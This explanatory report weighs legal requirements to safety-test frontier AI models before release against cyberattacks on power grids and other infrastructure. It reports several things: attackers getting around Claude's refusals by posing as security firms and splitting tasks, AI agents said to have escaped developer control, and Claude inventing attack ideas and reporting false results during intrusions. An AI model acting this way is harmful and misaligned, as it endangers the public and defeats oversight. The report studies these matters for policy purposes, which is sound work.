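# Requiring safety tests of AI models before release to prevent attacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure

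## What is a pre-deployment testing requirement, and what is it meant to prevent?

A pre-deployment testing requirement is a legal duty on the developer of an AI model to find out, before other people can use the model, whether it could cause or help cause severe harm. Severe harm here means dozens of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. The duty applies to the handful of companies that train the largest general-purpose models. The aim is to discover dangerous abilities while the developer can still withhold the model or add protections.

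Legislators worry most that AI models will help people with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks. The usual example of a cyberattack is one on the power grid. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, for instance, describes someone using a model to orchestrate large-scale attacks on power grids or financial systems.

Much of the vocabulary for these requirements comes from two California bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models and forbidden the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. The state legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, he signed a much narrower successor, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess such risks and what they found, but the act itself does not bar a release based on any test result.

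### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the top of the capability range, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have used the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, including those from later rounds of training (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at exactly that speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold.

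Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company that developed it. The company might offer the model to subscribers through an app, sell other businesses access to it, or post its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output) for anyone to download. Under SB 53, giving an outside laboratory access to a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so outsiders can test a model before it is deployed.

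Statutes differ on whether a company must test a model before using it internally. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required developers to test a model before using it for anything beyond training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. A company that used an untested model to work on its own software would have broken that rule, even if it never released the model to customers.

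Pre-deployment testing examines what a model can do, how it behaves when it works unsupervised, and whether its safeguards work. For example, testers might place a model in a cyber range, a simulated computer network where attacks do no real damage, and see whether it can get from an office computer to the controllers that open and close circuit breakers.

The protections are called safeguards. Some are trained into the model, such as refusing to write code for disabling a substation. Others are added around the model, including filters that block suspicious requests, staff who monitor accounts for misuse, and rules that restrict the most capable version to vetted customers. A model's abilities and its safeguards need separate tests, because a very capable model may be safe enough to release with strong safeguards but unsafe without them.

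SB 1047 defines critical infrastructure as any physical or virtual asset, system or network whose loss would have a debilitating effect on physical or economic security, public health or safety in the state. The power grid, a city's water supply and a hospital network are clear examples. Because the definition depends on the consequences of losing a system and doesn't list sectors, a payment network could qualify as readily as a dam.

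For the harm at issue, SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" and SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk", each with its own definition. "Severe harm" is a convenient general term for both.

### Three routes to harm

A city could lose its power because of an AI model in three quite different ways.

One risk is misuse, where someone deliberately uses the model to cause damage. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service might ask it to find weaknesses in a utility's network, write code that exploits them, or carry out the whole intrusion.

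The model may also attack without anyone asking it to. Developers now run models as agents, which carry out long tasks without constant human supervision, and an agent pursuing another goal might break into a system that blocks its progress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, from October 2026, refers to recent security incidents in which agents escaped their developers' control. It mentions no damage to physical infrastructure, so these incidents support the worry about autonomous attacks but don't show that a model would or could black out a city.

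Harm can also come from malfunction, when a grid operator puts an AI system in charge of equipment, or comes to rely on its warnings, and the system fails. This can happen without a hostile user, and even if the model has no hacking ability.

These testing laws and bills concern misuse and autonomous attack. SB 1047 addressed both in one clause, which covered a model that conducted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or gave precise instructions for one. SB 53's clause on cyberattacks is narrower and covers only conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A hacker who directs a model step by step seems to fall outside it. But misuse and autonomous attack can overlap. If someone gives an agent a hostile goal and leaves it alone for a week, a human intended the harm but nobody supervised the conduct, and SB 53's wording could well apply.

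To test for misuse, testers play the attacker and try as hard as they can to get the model to help. To test whether the model would attack on its own, they must also give it harmless tasks and watch for actions nobody requested.

The EU's AI Act deals with malfunction through its "high-risk" category, which depends on what an AI system is used for, not how powerful its model is. A system intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight before it goes on sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers.

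The high-risk category excludes some AI systems used in power grids. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), also narrowed what counts as a safety component by requiring that the provider intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples that refers to draft guidelines, lists as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown. It excludes systems that forecast demand and systems that monitor the grid's communication networks solely for cyber intrusions. It also excludes a system whose faulty forecasts of grid imbalances could affect grid stability, because the Commission sees no direct link between the system and the potential harm.

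### Six choices in any testing requirement

Whoever drafts a testing requirement has to settle six matters, and the laws and bills differ on all of them.

1. Which models does it cover? SB 53 uses the 10^26 line and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 1047 would have added a cost test of $100 million in computing at market prices. The EU's own line for general-purpose models, at 10^25 operations, is ten times lower. Any such line invites companies to stop just short of it, a worry that Brookings reports among observers of the California law, and training compute is in any case only a proxy for what a model can do. California's legislators half conceded this. Their findings in SB 53 accept that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk too, and the state's Department of Technology must reconsider the definitions every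 year, starting by 1 January 2027.

2. Which harms count? The drafter picks both a kind of event and a size. SB 53 looks to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, SB 1047 set the bar at mass casualties or $500 million. An attack on the grid that did $700 million in damage and hurt few people would have met the vetoed bill's threshold and would miss the enacted one.

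3. Which tests must the developer run? Legislators can prescribe them or leave them to the developer, and California's have left them to the developer. SB 1047 would have let each company design its own procedure, provided that it recorded the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Under SB 53 a large developer describes its own thresholds and assessments in a "frontier AI framework", which it must publish and then follow. In California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of a draft from July of that year, committee staff observed that the bill prescribed no particular standards for such plans. This freedom lets the tests improve without a new statute, but it also makes one company's results hard to compare with another's.

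4. What result is acceptable? Suppose that a model, with its safeguards on, takes control of a simulated substation in one attempt out of twenty. Under SB 1047 the developer would have had to ask whether that left an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A bipartisan federal bill, in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a balancing test, in which the anticipated benefits of the model must outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. Under SB 53 the developer compares the result with thresholds that it wrote itself. One attempt in twenty could pass under one of these standards and fail under another.

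5. Who judges? It may be the developer alone, though SB 53 obliges large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It may be an auditor, whom SB 1047 would have made developers hire every year. A draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and whom the companies may pay, so long as the payment does not depend on the outcome, as CNA relates from a Politico report. Or it may be the state. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a federal bill under which developers would have to hand their models to the National Security Agency for review before release. Its sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, holds that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers.

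6. What follows from a bad result? At the mild end the developer publishes a summary and decides for itself, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks SB 53's rules. SB 1047 would have banned the release outright. Under Gottheimer's bill, deployment would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations, although a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the civil penalty for violations at up to $10 million per day.

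These choices depend on one another. A ban on release does little if the developer writes, runs and interprets the tests with nobody checking, and even excellent tests by a government reviewer do little if the results have no consequences. SB 53 is fairly strong on disclosure but weak on consequences. It requires large developers to assess and report, but not to pass, so whether it counts as a testing requirement depends on how strictly one reads the word "requirement".

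The current federal arrangement does not go even that far. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order under which companies may voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days early, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). MeriTalk notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

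### Dates

- 21 July 2023: seven AI companies give the White House voluntary commitments, which include testing before release.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs executive order 14110 on AI.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes order 14110.
- 12 June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, a frontier-model bill; the governor signs it in December.
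- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- 2026: Illinois follows with frontier-model legislation of its own.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary early access. A discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, bears the same date.
- 23 July 2026: members of both parties introduce the FRONTIER Act in the House.
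- 10 November 2026: Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduce the American AI Security Act.

None of the federal bills had become law by mid-November 2026. The midterm elections that month gave Democrats majorities in the incoming Congress, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models. The law firm cautions that the scope and timing of any law remain uncertain because Republicans hold the White House.

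## How could an AI model contribute to an attack on a power grid?

An AI model could do part of the work that attacking a power grid now requires from skilled hackers and control engineers. It could write attack code, study equipment manuals and run many intrusions at once. By late 2026 there was good evidence that hackers were using models in the early stages of such attacks, but little evidence that they were using them in the last stages, when attackers cut the power.

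### The stages of an attack

A utility has an office network, which carries email, bills and documents, and an operational technology network, whose computers and controllers run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines. Many of these devices are programmable logic controllers, which Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026) describes as small industrial computers that open valves, run pumps and control machinery. Control room staff monitor and command them through supervisory software.

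An attack typically has five stages. The attackers first enter the office network, often with stolen passwords or through a remote-access device exposed to the internet. They then cross to the operational technology, which a careful utility keeps behind a barrier. Next they learn which controller runs which machine and what happens when that machine stops. They then disrupt the physical process, for example by opening breakers. Finally, they hinder repair by erasing software or locking staff out, so that a fault engineers could have fixed in minutes lasts for hours or days.

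Attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025 show how such attacks work in practice. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber-incident teams, describes most of them. The largest target was a heat-and-power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attackers went through the plant's office network, which is the usual route. Intruders had first appeared in that network between March and May 2025 and were particularly interested in machines whose names suggested industrial control. CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people who attacked in December. On 29 December the attackers launched software that destroys files. The plant's security tools stopped it after it had started running on more than 100 machines.

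A smaller heat-and-power plant fared worse. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers bypassed its office network by first breaking into a wind farm, whose remote-access device required a password but no second proof of identity. From there they reached a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to communicate with its sites. A controller at the plant was on the same network and still had its factory password, which gave the attackers a way into the plant's operational technology.

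The attackers spent a week exploring. On 29 December they returned at about 5:30 a.m., put several controllers into stop mode and set passwords that prevented staff from restarting them. The steam turbine stopped, and so did the system that treats the plant's process water. They also made ten communications devices unreachable by changing their passwords and addresses, and wrecked the controller they had come in through.

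Staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of the programs. The outage at the plant was short, and none of its customers lost heat or electricity. Managers at first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance that day.

### Why the last stages are hard

A technique that works against a bank's office network will often work against a ministry's or a utility's, because all three use the same software. Industrial sites differ much more, and to do lasting damage an intruder has to understand the machinery as well as the code. An intruder who reads a controller's program may learn that it opens a certain switch when a certain reading rises, but not that the switch feeds a cooling pump or that a second pump will start automatically.

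Few hackers have had that knowledge, and acquiring it took time. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial-security company, told Axios (*AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, 2026) that attackers might once have had to obtain the devices or pore over technical manuals.

Even the attackers in Poland, who had months to prepare, did fairly crude things. At the smaller plant they stopped machines, which takes less understanding than making them run dangerously. They also tried to reach one make of motor drive but failed, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete, according to CERT Polska. At some 30 wind and solar farms they damaged the equipment that lets grid operators monitor and control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska noted that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk.

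Grids also have physical defences that don't depend on keeping hackers out. Protective relays detect faults and disconnect the affected line or machine, usually before the fault can destroy it. A destroyed transformer can take months to replace, while engineers can reconnect an intact one the same day. But modern relays are computers too, and in two cases in Poland the attackers disabled some by deleting files the relays needed to run.

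Staff can often take equipment off remote control and operate it by hand. This is slow and requires enough people who know how to do it, but it can prevent a long outage if the control room is lost.

Spare capacity also helps, because operators normally run a grid so that it can survive the sudden loss of its largest power station or line. CERT Polska reported that Poland's grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating together. But this margin would not protect against an attacker who could take out several large stations at once.

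### What past attacks did

The three best-known cases of hackers cutting off the public's electricity all happened in Ukraine. In December 2015 attackers took over control-room computers at regional distribution companies and opened breakers remotely. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports that the attack affected 250,000 people. Crews restored power within about six hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. An attack on a transmission substation in December 2016 blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

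The third case came in October 2022, when hackers tripped breakers at a substation while Russia was firing missiles at the Ukrainian grid. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, did not report how many customers were affected or how long the outage lasted. Even with those figures, the missile damage would make it hard to tell how much of the disruption the hackers caused.

Elsewhere the physical effects have been smaller. In July 2026 a cyberattack shut a British power plant for four days, but the plant was a small generator, and the government said the wider energy system was never at risk (The Irish Times, 2026). Press reports blamed hackers linked to Iran. According to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*, the government confirmed the incident but did not formally attribute it to anyone. Newsday lists attacks on a Swedish heating plant,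 a Norwegian dam and a Danish water utility, and reports that the Danish attack left some houses without water.

Past cyberattacks have caused short outages, but accidents have caused far worse ones. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. A joint US–Canadian task force estimated that it affected 50 million people, 200 times as many as the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine. Parts of the United States had no power for four days.

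The 2003 blackout began when power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees. A software fault had silenced the alarms in the local utility's control room, so operators did not realize what was happening. As each line failed, its load shifted to other lines and overloaded them. Relays then disconnected lines and power stations to protect them, which spread the outage.

A deliberate attack could in principle start a cascade of failures like the one behind the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada. The attackers would have to know which parts of the grid were under strain, disable several of them at once and keep the operators from reacting in time. No known cyberattack has come close to this. The 2003 blackout shows how much damage such an attack could do, and a failure of monitoring software was part of its cause.

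### What AI adds at each stage

The strongest evidence is for AI helping attackers break into ordinary computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002, used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic discovered the campaign in September 2025. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

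Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The attackers got around Claude's refusals by pretending to work for security companies and dividing the operation into tasks that each looked harmless.

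The operators also had to check everything the model produced, because it reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The group was spying to collect data, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it tried to disrupt industrial equipment.

Less capable attackers have since adopted the same methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals and lone individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One group went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. For a utility, this means more people can get through the first stage of an attack, and its staff have less time to notice them.

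Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, summarizes Anthropic data on 832 accounts, of which 67.3 percent used AI to write malicious software. Only 6.5 percent used it to help them move around inside a network they had already entered, the kind of work that would bring an intruder closer to a control room. These figures are Anthropic's estimates about its own product, and they include some striking cases that may not be typical.

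Models can also find flaws in software, and that ability may matter more for operational technology than for office systems. Utilities patch industrial equipment slowly because they can't easily shut it down, so a newly found flaw stays useful to attackers for longer. But attackers don't need new flaws where basic security is weak. The attackers in Poland made much of their progress using factory-set passwords and remote logins that lacked two-factor authentication.

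#### Crossing to operational technology

The clearest case of AI helping an intruder towards operational technology comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organizations with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, an industrial security firm, to analyze those about a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area.

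Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion at a utility. In January 2026 the attacker, already inside the utility's office network, told Claude to gather information about the network. Claude found a server that passed data between the office and the industrial equipment and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in operational technology and no real knowledge of it. Claude then read the manufacturer's documents, assembled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the operational technology by any other route.

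An ordinary password stopped the attempt, but Claude had supplied both the idea of attacking the industrial side and enough background to try. It did this within hours of the attacker gaining access, and Dragos says the same work takes considerably longer by hand. Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program for the intrusion and kept repairing it as parts failed. The automation in Poland seems to have been much simpler. When an attack on one device in a network segment failed, the program did not go on to the next. An attacker with a model that can diagnose such failures could attack many different sites at once.

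#### Learning and disturbing the process

Attackers have also used AI to target industrial controllers directly. In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts that could read and change the memory and programs of a widely used family of controllers (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The scripts were disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. Energy was among the sectors the attackers targeted most.

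The agencies judged that the attackers were mainly exploring and preparing for later disruption. They did not report any power cut caused by the scripts. The attackers relied on known weaknesses, and the controllers most at risk were those their owners had left reachable from the internet. A controller's program reveals only part of the process, so it can help an intruder stop a turbine but won't show how the surrounding grid will respond.

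Attacks on US water systems in the summer of 2026 came closer to physical harm. Hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Axios links these attacks to a type of device that hackers were also targeting with an AI-generated script. This makes it plausible that AI played a part, but Axios does not establish that the script caused the pressure changes.

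There is even less evidence for electricity. In its 2026 report, Anthropic mentions criminals who broke into an energy company and claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. A sudden change in demand from enough chargers could destabilize a grid, but Anthropic does not confirm the claim or give the number of chargers.

#### Hindering repair

AI can write software that destroys files, and someone probably used it to do so during the Polish attacks. At a manufacturing company hit on the same day as the energy sites, CERT Polska found a destructive script with a section that a language model had probably written. That section had nonsensical comments and differed in style from the rest of the script. It overwrote about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but its method was slower than overwriting the whole file.

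The script could still make files unrecoverable, but destroying files is not the hard part of a grid attack. The software the attackers used at the energy sites showed no comparable signs of AI. A model would contribute more by working out which few systems engineers need for a restart and attacking those first. No published case from 2025 or 2026 shows a model doing that.

### How specialists read the evidence

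The security firm Dragos says some of the public discussion has amplified fear and hype. Its investigators have not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt industrial systems, and they find that current models offer no new abilities specific to such systems. Experts who spoke to Axios likewise saw no fundamental change in how hackers break in. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace pointed to problems that utilities have had for years, such as exposed equipment and difficulty patching it.

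Past grid attacks give this view some support. The attackers in Ukraine and Poland were capable even without AI, but they caused only short outages or none. If relays, manual control and spare capacity limited the damage, then a tool that helps attackers write code faster may not change the outcome much.

The five US agencies would agree with much of this, since their warning about the Siemens controllers is explicitly about old weaknesses. But they say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to exploit such weaknesses. Few people understand both hacking and industrial control, which has helped protect utilities with poor security. A model that can explain the equipment reduces that protection. Dragos also expects attackers to need less and less industrial knowledge as models improve, and expects firewalls, patches and passwords to give less protection on their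 own.

Current evidence suggests that AI is increasing the number of people who could gain access to a poorly protected controller and stop the machine it runs. Several such attacks at once could seriously affect the towns involved. The evidence does not show that a model can help someone plan a cascading blackout like the one in 2003, which would require knowing the whole grid and its condition on a particular day.

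However, published cases may understate how much attackers use AI. Dragos could trace Claude's role in Mexico only because researchers had recovered the attacker's files, and in Poland the attackers erased many of the logs that might have shown how they worked. Developers can monitor only their own services, and Mishcon de Reya notes that sophisticated attackers may therefore choose open-source models or other providers.

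The record of real attacks is also a poor guide to what the most capable models could do without additional safeguards. The cyberattacks in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards. This may be a sign that the safeguards work.

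## Why test models before release instead of relying on promises, lawsuits or a better-defended grid?

The case for testing before release is that a developer can find a dangerous ability in its own laboratory more cheaply, and with less damage, than everyone else can find it through an attack. Supporters of a legal duty also have to show that it would achieve something that company promises, lawsuits and stronger grid security would not. Their argument has five premises:

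1. Nobody knows what a new model can do until someone measures it.
2. The harm could be very large, and much of it would fall on people who never used the model.
3. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.
4. The developer can find the danger more cheaply than anyone else.
5. Competition rewards developers that skip the work.

### How well the premises hold up

A model's abilities emerge from training; developers don't write them line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, finds that developers cannot always predict how a newly trained model will behave. For example, on CyberGym, a hacking test that measures how well a model can reproduce software flaws, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and the company's next best model 66.6 percent, according to Infobae's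 *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026). People could have guessed that the newer model would do better, but they needed a test to learn by how much. Tests can also miss abilities, so measurement is necessary but may not be enough.

The people who would suffer in a blackout have no say in how a developer builds its model. A patient on a home ventilator hasn't accepted the model's terms of use, and the subscription price doesn't reflect the risk to her. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure because the developer doesn't bear the full cost of its product.

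The possible size of the harm is harder to establish, since no known cyberattack has caused anything like the 2003 blackout. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that policymakers need not wait for harm to occur, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. But physicists can calculate what a bomb will do, and nobody has a comparably reliable account of how a model would help someone black out a region.

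A developer can't recall a dangerous model after publishing its weights. Websites can delete their copies, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep it, share it and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Most of the strongest models, however, run on their developers' own servers. If a developer learns after release that one of these is dangerous, it can add a filter or withdraw the model the same day. That may still be too late to stop an attack, and someone could steal the weights, but developers' greater control over hosted models is a reason to test open-weight models more strictly.

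Developers have most of what a tester needs: the model, the engineers who built it, the computing power and the results of earlier tests. Outsiders can't build their own copy, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Without testing by the developer, each of the roughly 3,000 electric utilities in the United States would have to work out for itself how attackers could use the latest model against it. But developers know little about substations, and they don't see governments' classified intelligence about attackers. They can easily find out whether a model writes good attack code, but they need help to judge what the code would do to a grid.

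Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Yet the leading developers do test their models, and they have their own reasons to avoid a scandal. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks. Competition probably makes tests shorter and shallower more often than it eliminates them.

### Acting on limited evidence

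The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of Bengio's review, describes an "evidence dilemma" for legislators. AI can advance quickly and unexpectedly, while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. Legislators who act early may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public unprepared for a sudden jump in what models can do.

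Critics of AI safety laws argue that the evidence is too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53. Supporters of testing can answer that tests produce evidence. If several years of tests find little ability to attack infrastructure, legislators can relax the rule, and the mistake will have wasted some time and money. It would be harder to recover if they required no tests and a released model turned out to be capable of such attacks.

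Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend policies that produce evidence, which they call "trust but verify". Developers would publish how they test and what they find, outside evaluators would check those claims, and the law would protect employees who report problems. But they neither endorse nor oppose any particular bill, and their recommendations stop well short of a ban on releasing models that do badly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

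The evidence has improved since 2025, at least for hacking. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, that some risks have moved from hypothesis to documented fact. Their example is models that found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. This makes it harder to argue that requiring tests for hacking ability is premature. There is still much less evidence to support a rule that blocks releases because of the risk of a regional blackout.

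### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

US law already requires companies to test some products before they sell them. A drug maker must run clinical trials and satisfy the Food and Drug Administration. An aircraft manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration that a new design meets its safety standards. Patients and passengers can't judge these products for themselves, just as users can't judge a frontier model, and in each case a fault is much cheaper to fix before thousands of people depend on the product.

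But aircraft engineers know how safe an airliner must be, because regulators expect any failure that would bring one down to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A developer might report that its model broke into a simulated utility in three of fifty attempts, but there is no agreement on whether that is too many or on what the simulated utility should look like.

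Drugs also have a defined use. The regulator approves a pill for a certain condition at a certain dose, and the trial measures its effect on patients with that condition. The same frontier model may draft a contract and correct a turbine controller's code, using tools its developer has never seen. Testers have to guess at these uses, including those of attackers looking for anything the tests missed.

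Drug trials also take years, and AI models don't stay current that long. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help people with dangerous biological work. Anthropic (2026) reports that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

Pesticides, one of the examples Bommasani and colleagues use, may be a better comparison. A pesticide can drift onto people who never bought it. US regulators evaluate toxicity studies and re-evaluate products as scientific knowledge changes. They can also grant conditional registrations and emergency exemptions so that farmers don't lose a crop while waiting for a decision. A testing rule for AI could include all of these provisions. One important difference, which Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, is that a government can control pesticide use within its borders far more easily than it can control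 software.

### Voluntary promises

The best argument for voluntary promises is that they can work sooner than laws and adapt more easily. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when no US state had a frontier-model law. The policy called for stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Legislators in California and New York later drew on the same ideas.

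In the policy, Anthropic also promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that omits this promise. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", since the overall risk depends on what every developer does. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

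The promise was never quite unconditional, though many people had understood it that way. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version also allowed this if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards. The new policy is more open about these conditions. Its strictest measures are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic commits to a shorter list whatever its competitors do.

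Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably for these reasons, and because they think it is better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would probably break. They still believe that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they note that Anthropic will mostly be judging its own progress.

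The new policy also drops cyber operations altogether, a change that bears more directly on the power grid. The old policy listed them as an ability that Anthropic was assessing, though not as a formal risk category. Anthropic gave no reason for the change, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may consider cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It still measures its models' hacking ability, as the CyberGym scores show. But a company can stop covering a danger in its own policy, which it can't do with a statute such as SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk includes some cyberattacks. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties.

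The episode strongly supports the premise about competition, because Anthropic had emphasized its safety promises more than most companies. A law binding every developer in the market would relieve some of the pressure Anthropic describes. But it wouldn't remove the company's second reason for the change. Anthropic found that test results sometimes didn't clearly show whether a model close to a danger threshold had crossed it. A regulator deciding whether to block a release would face the same uncertainty.

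### Lawsuits after the fact

One clear advantage of lawsuits over a testing requirement is that nobody has to decide in advance which tests matter. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it carelessly causes has a reason to look for dangers itself, using whatever methods work best at the time. Courts can also apply existing law to a new technology without waiting for a legislature. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts expect liability to play a key role in protecting people whom AI systems harm.

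After an attack on a power grid, victims who sued would first have to prove that a particular model helped the attacker and that the developer's carelessness made that help possible. Intruders often destroy the evidence, and few investigators will recover the attacker's own files, as those in Mexico did. Several companies may also share responsibility. One might have trained the model, another built an application on it, and a third failed to secure the controller.

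Even a victim with good evidence might recover nothing. Courts in most US states generally don't award negligence damages to people who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. Much of the cost of a blackout is purely financial, such as a shop's lost sales or a factory's lost production.

The damages could also exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $40 billion in damage. The expected harm is $40 million, so removing the risk is worth up to $40 million to society. But the company can't lose more than $10 billion, so removing the risk is worth only $10 million to the company. Estimates of the 2003 blackout's cost to the United States ran from about $4 billion to $10 billion. The largest AI developers could probably pay that much, but a developer with annual revenue just above SB 53's $500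 million threshold probably couldn't.

Finally, the developer would blame the attacker. A defendant may escape liability for negligence when someone else's deliberate crime, which lawyers call an intervening cause, comes between its own carelessness and the harm. This defence is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, so lawsuits may discourage testing. A developer whose tests show that its model can write working attacks on grid controllers has created evidence against itself, while one that never ran the tests can say it didn't know. A court might decide years later that the developer should have tested, but a legal duty to test would remove that excuse from the start.

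Lawsuits can also punish the culprit without removing the danger. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program infected 5 to 10 percent of the computers on the internet within a day in 1988. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses his program had exploited remained. Tobacco lawsuits did force companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years of the main settlement, but that settlement came in 1998, more than four decades after researchers had produced strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer.

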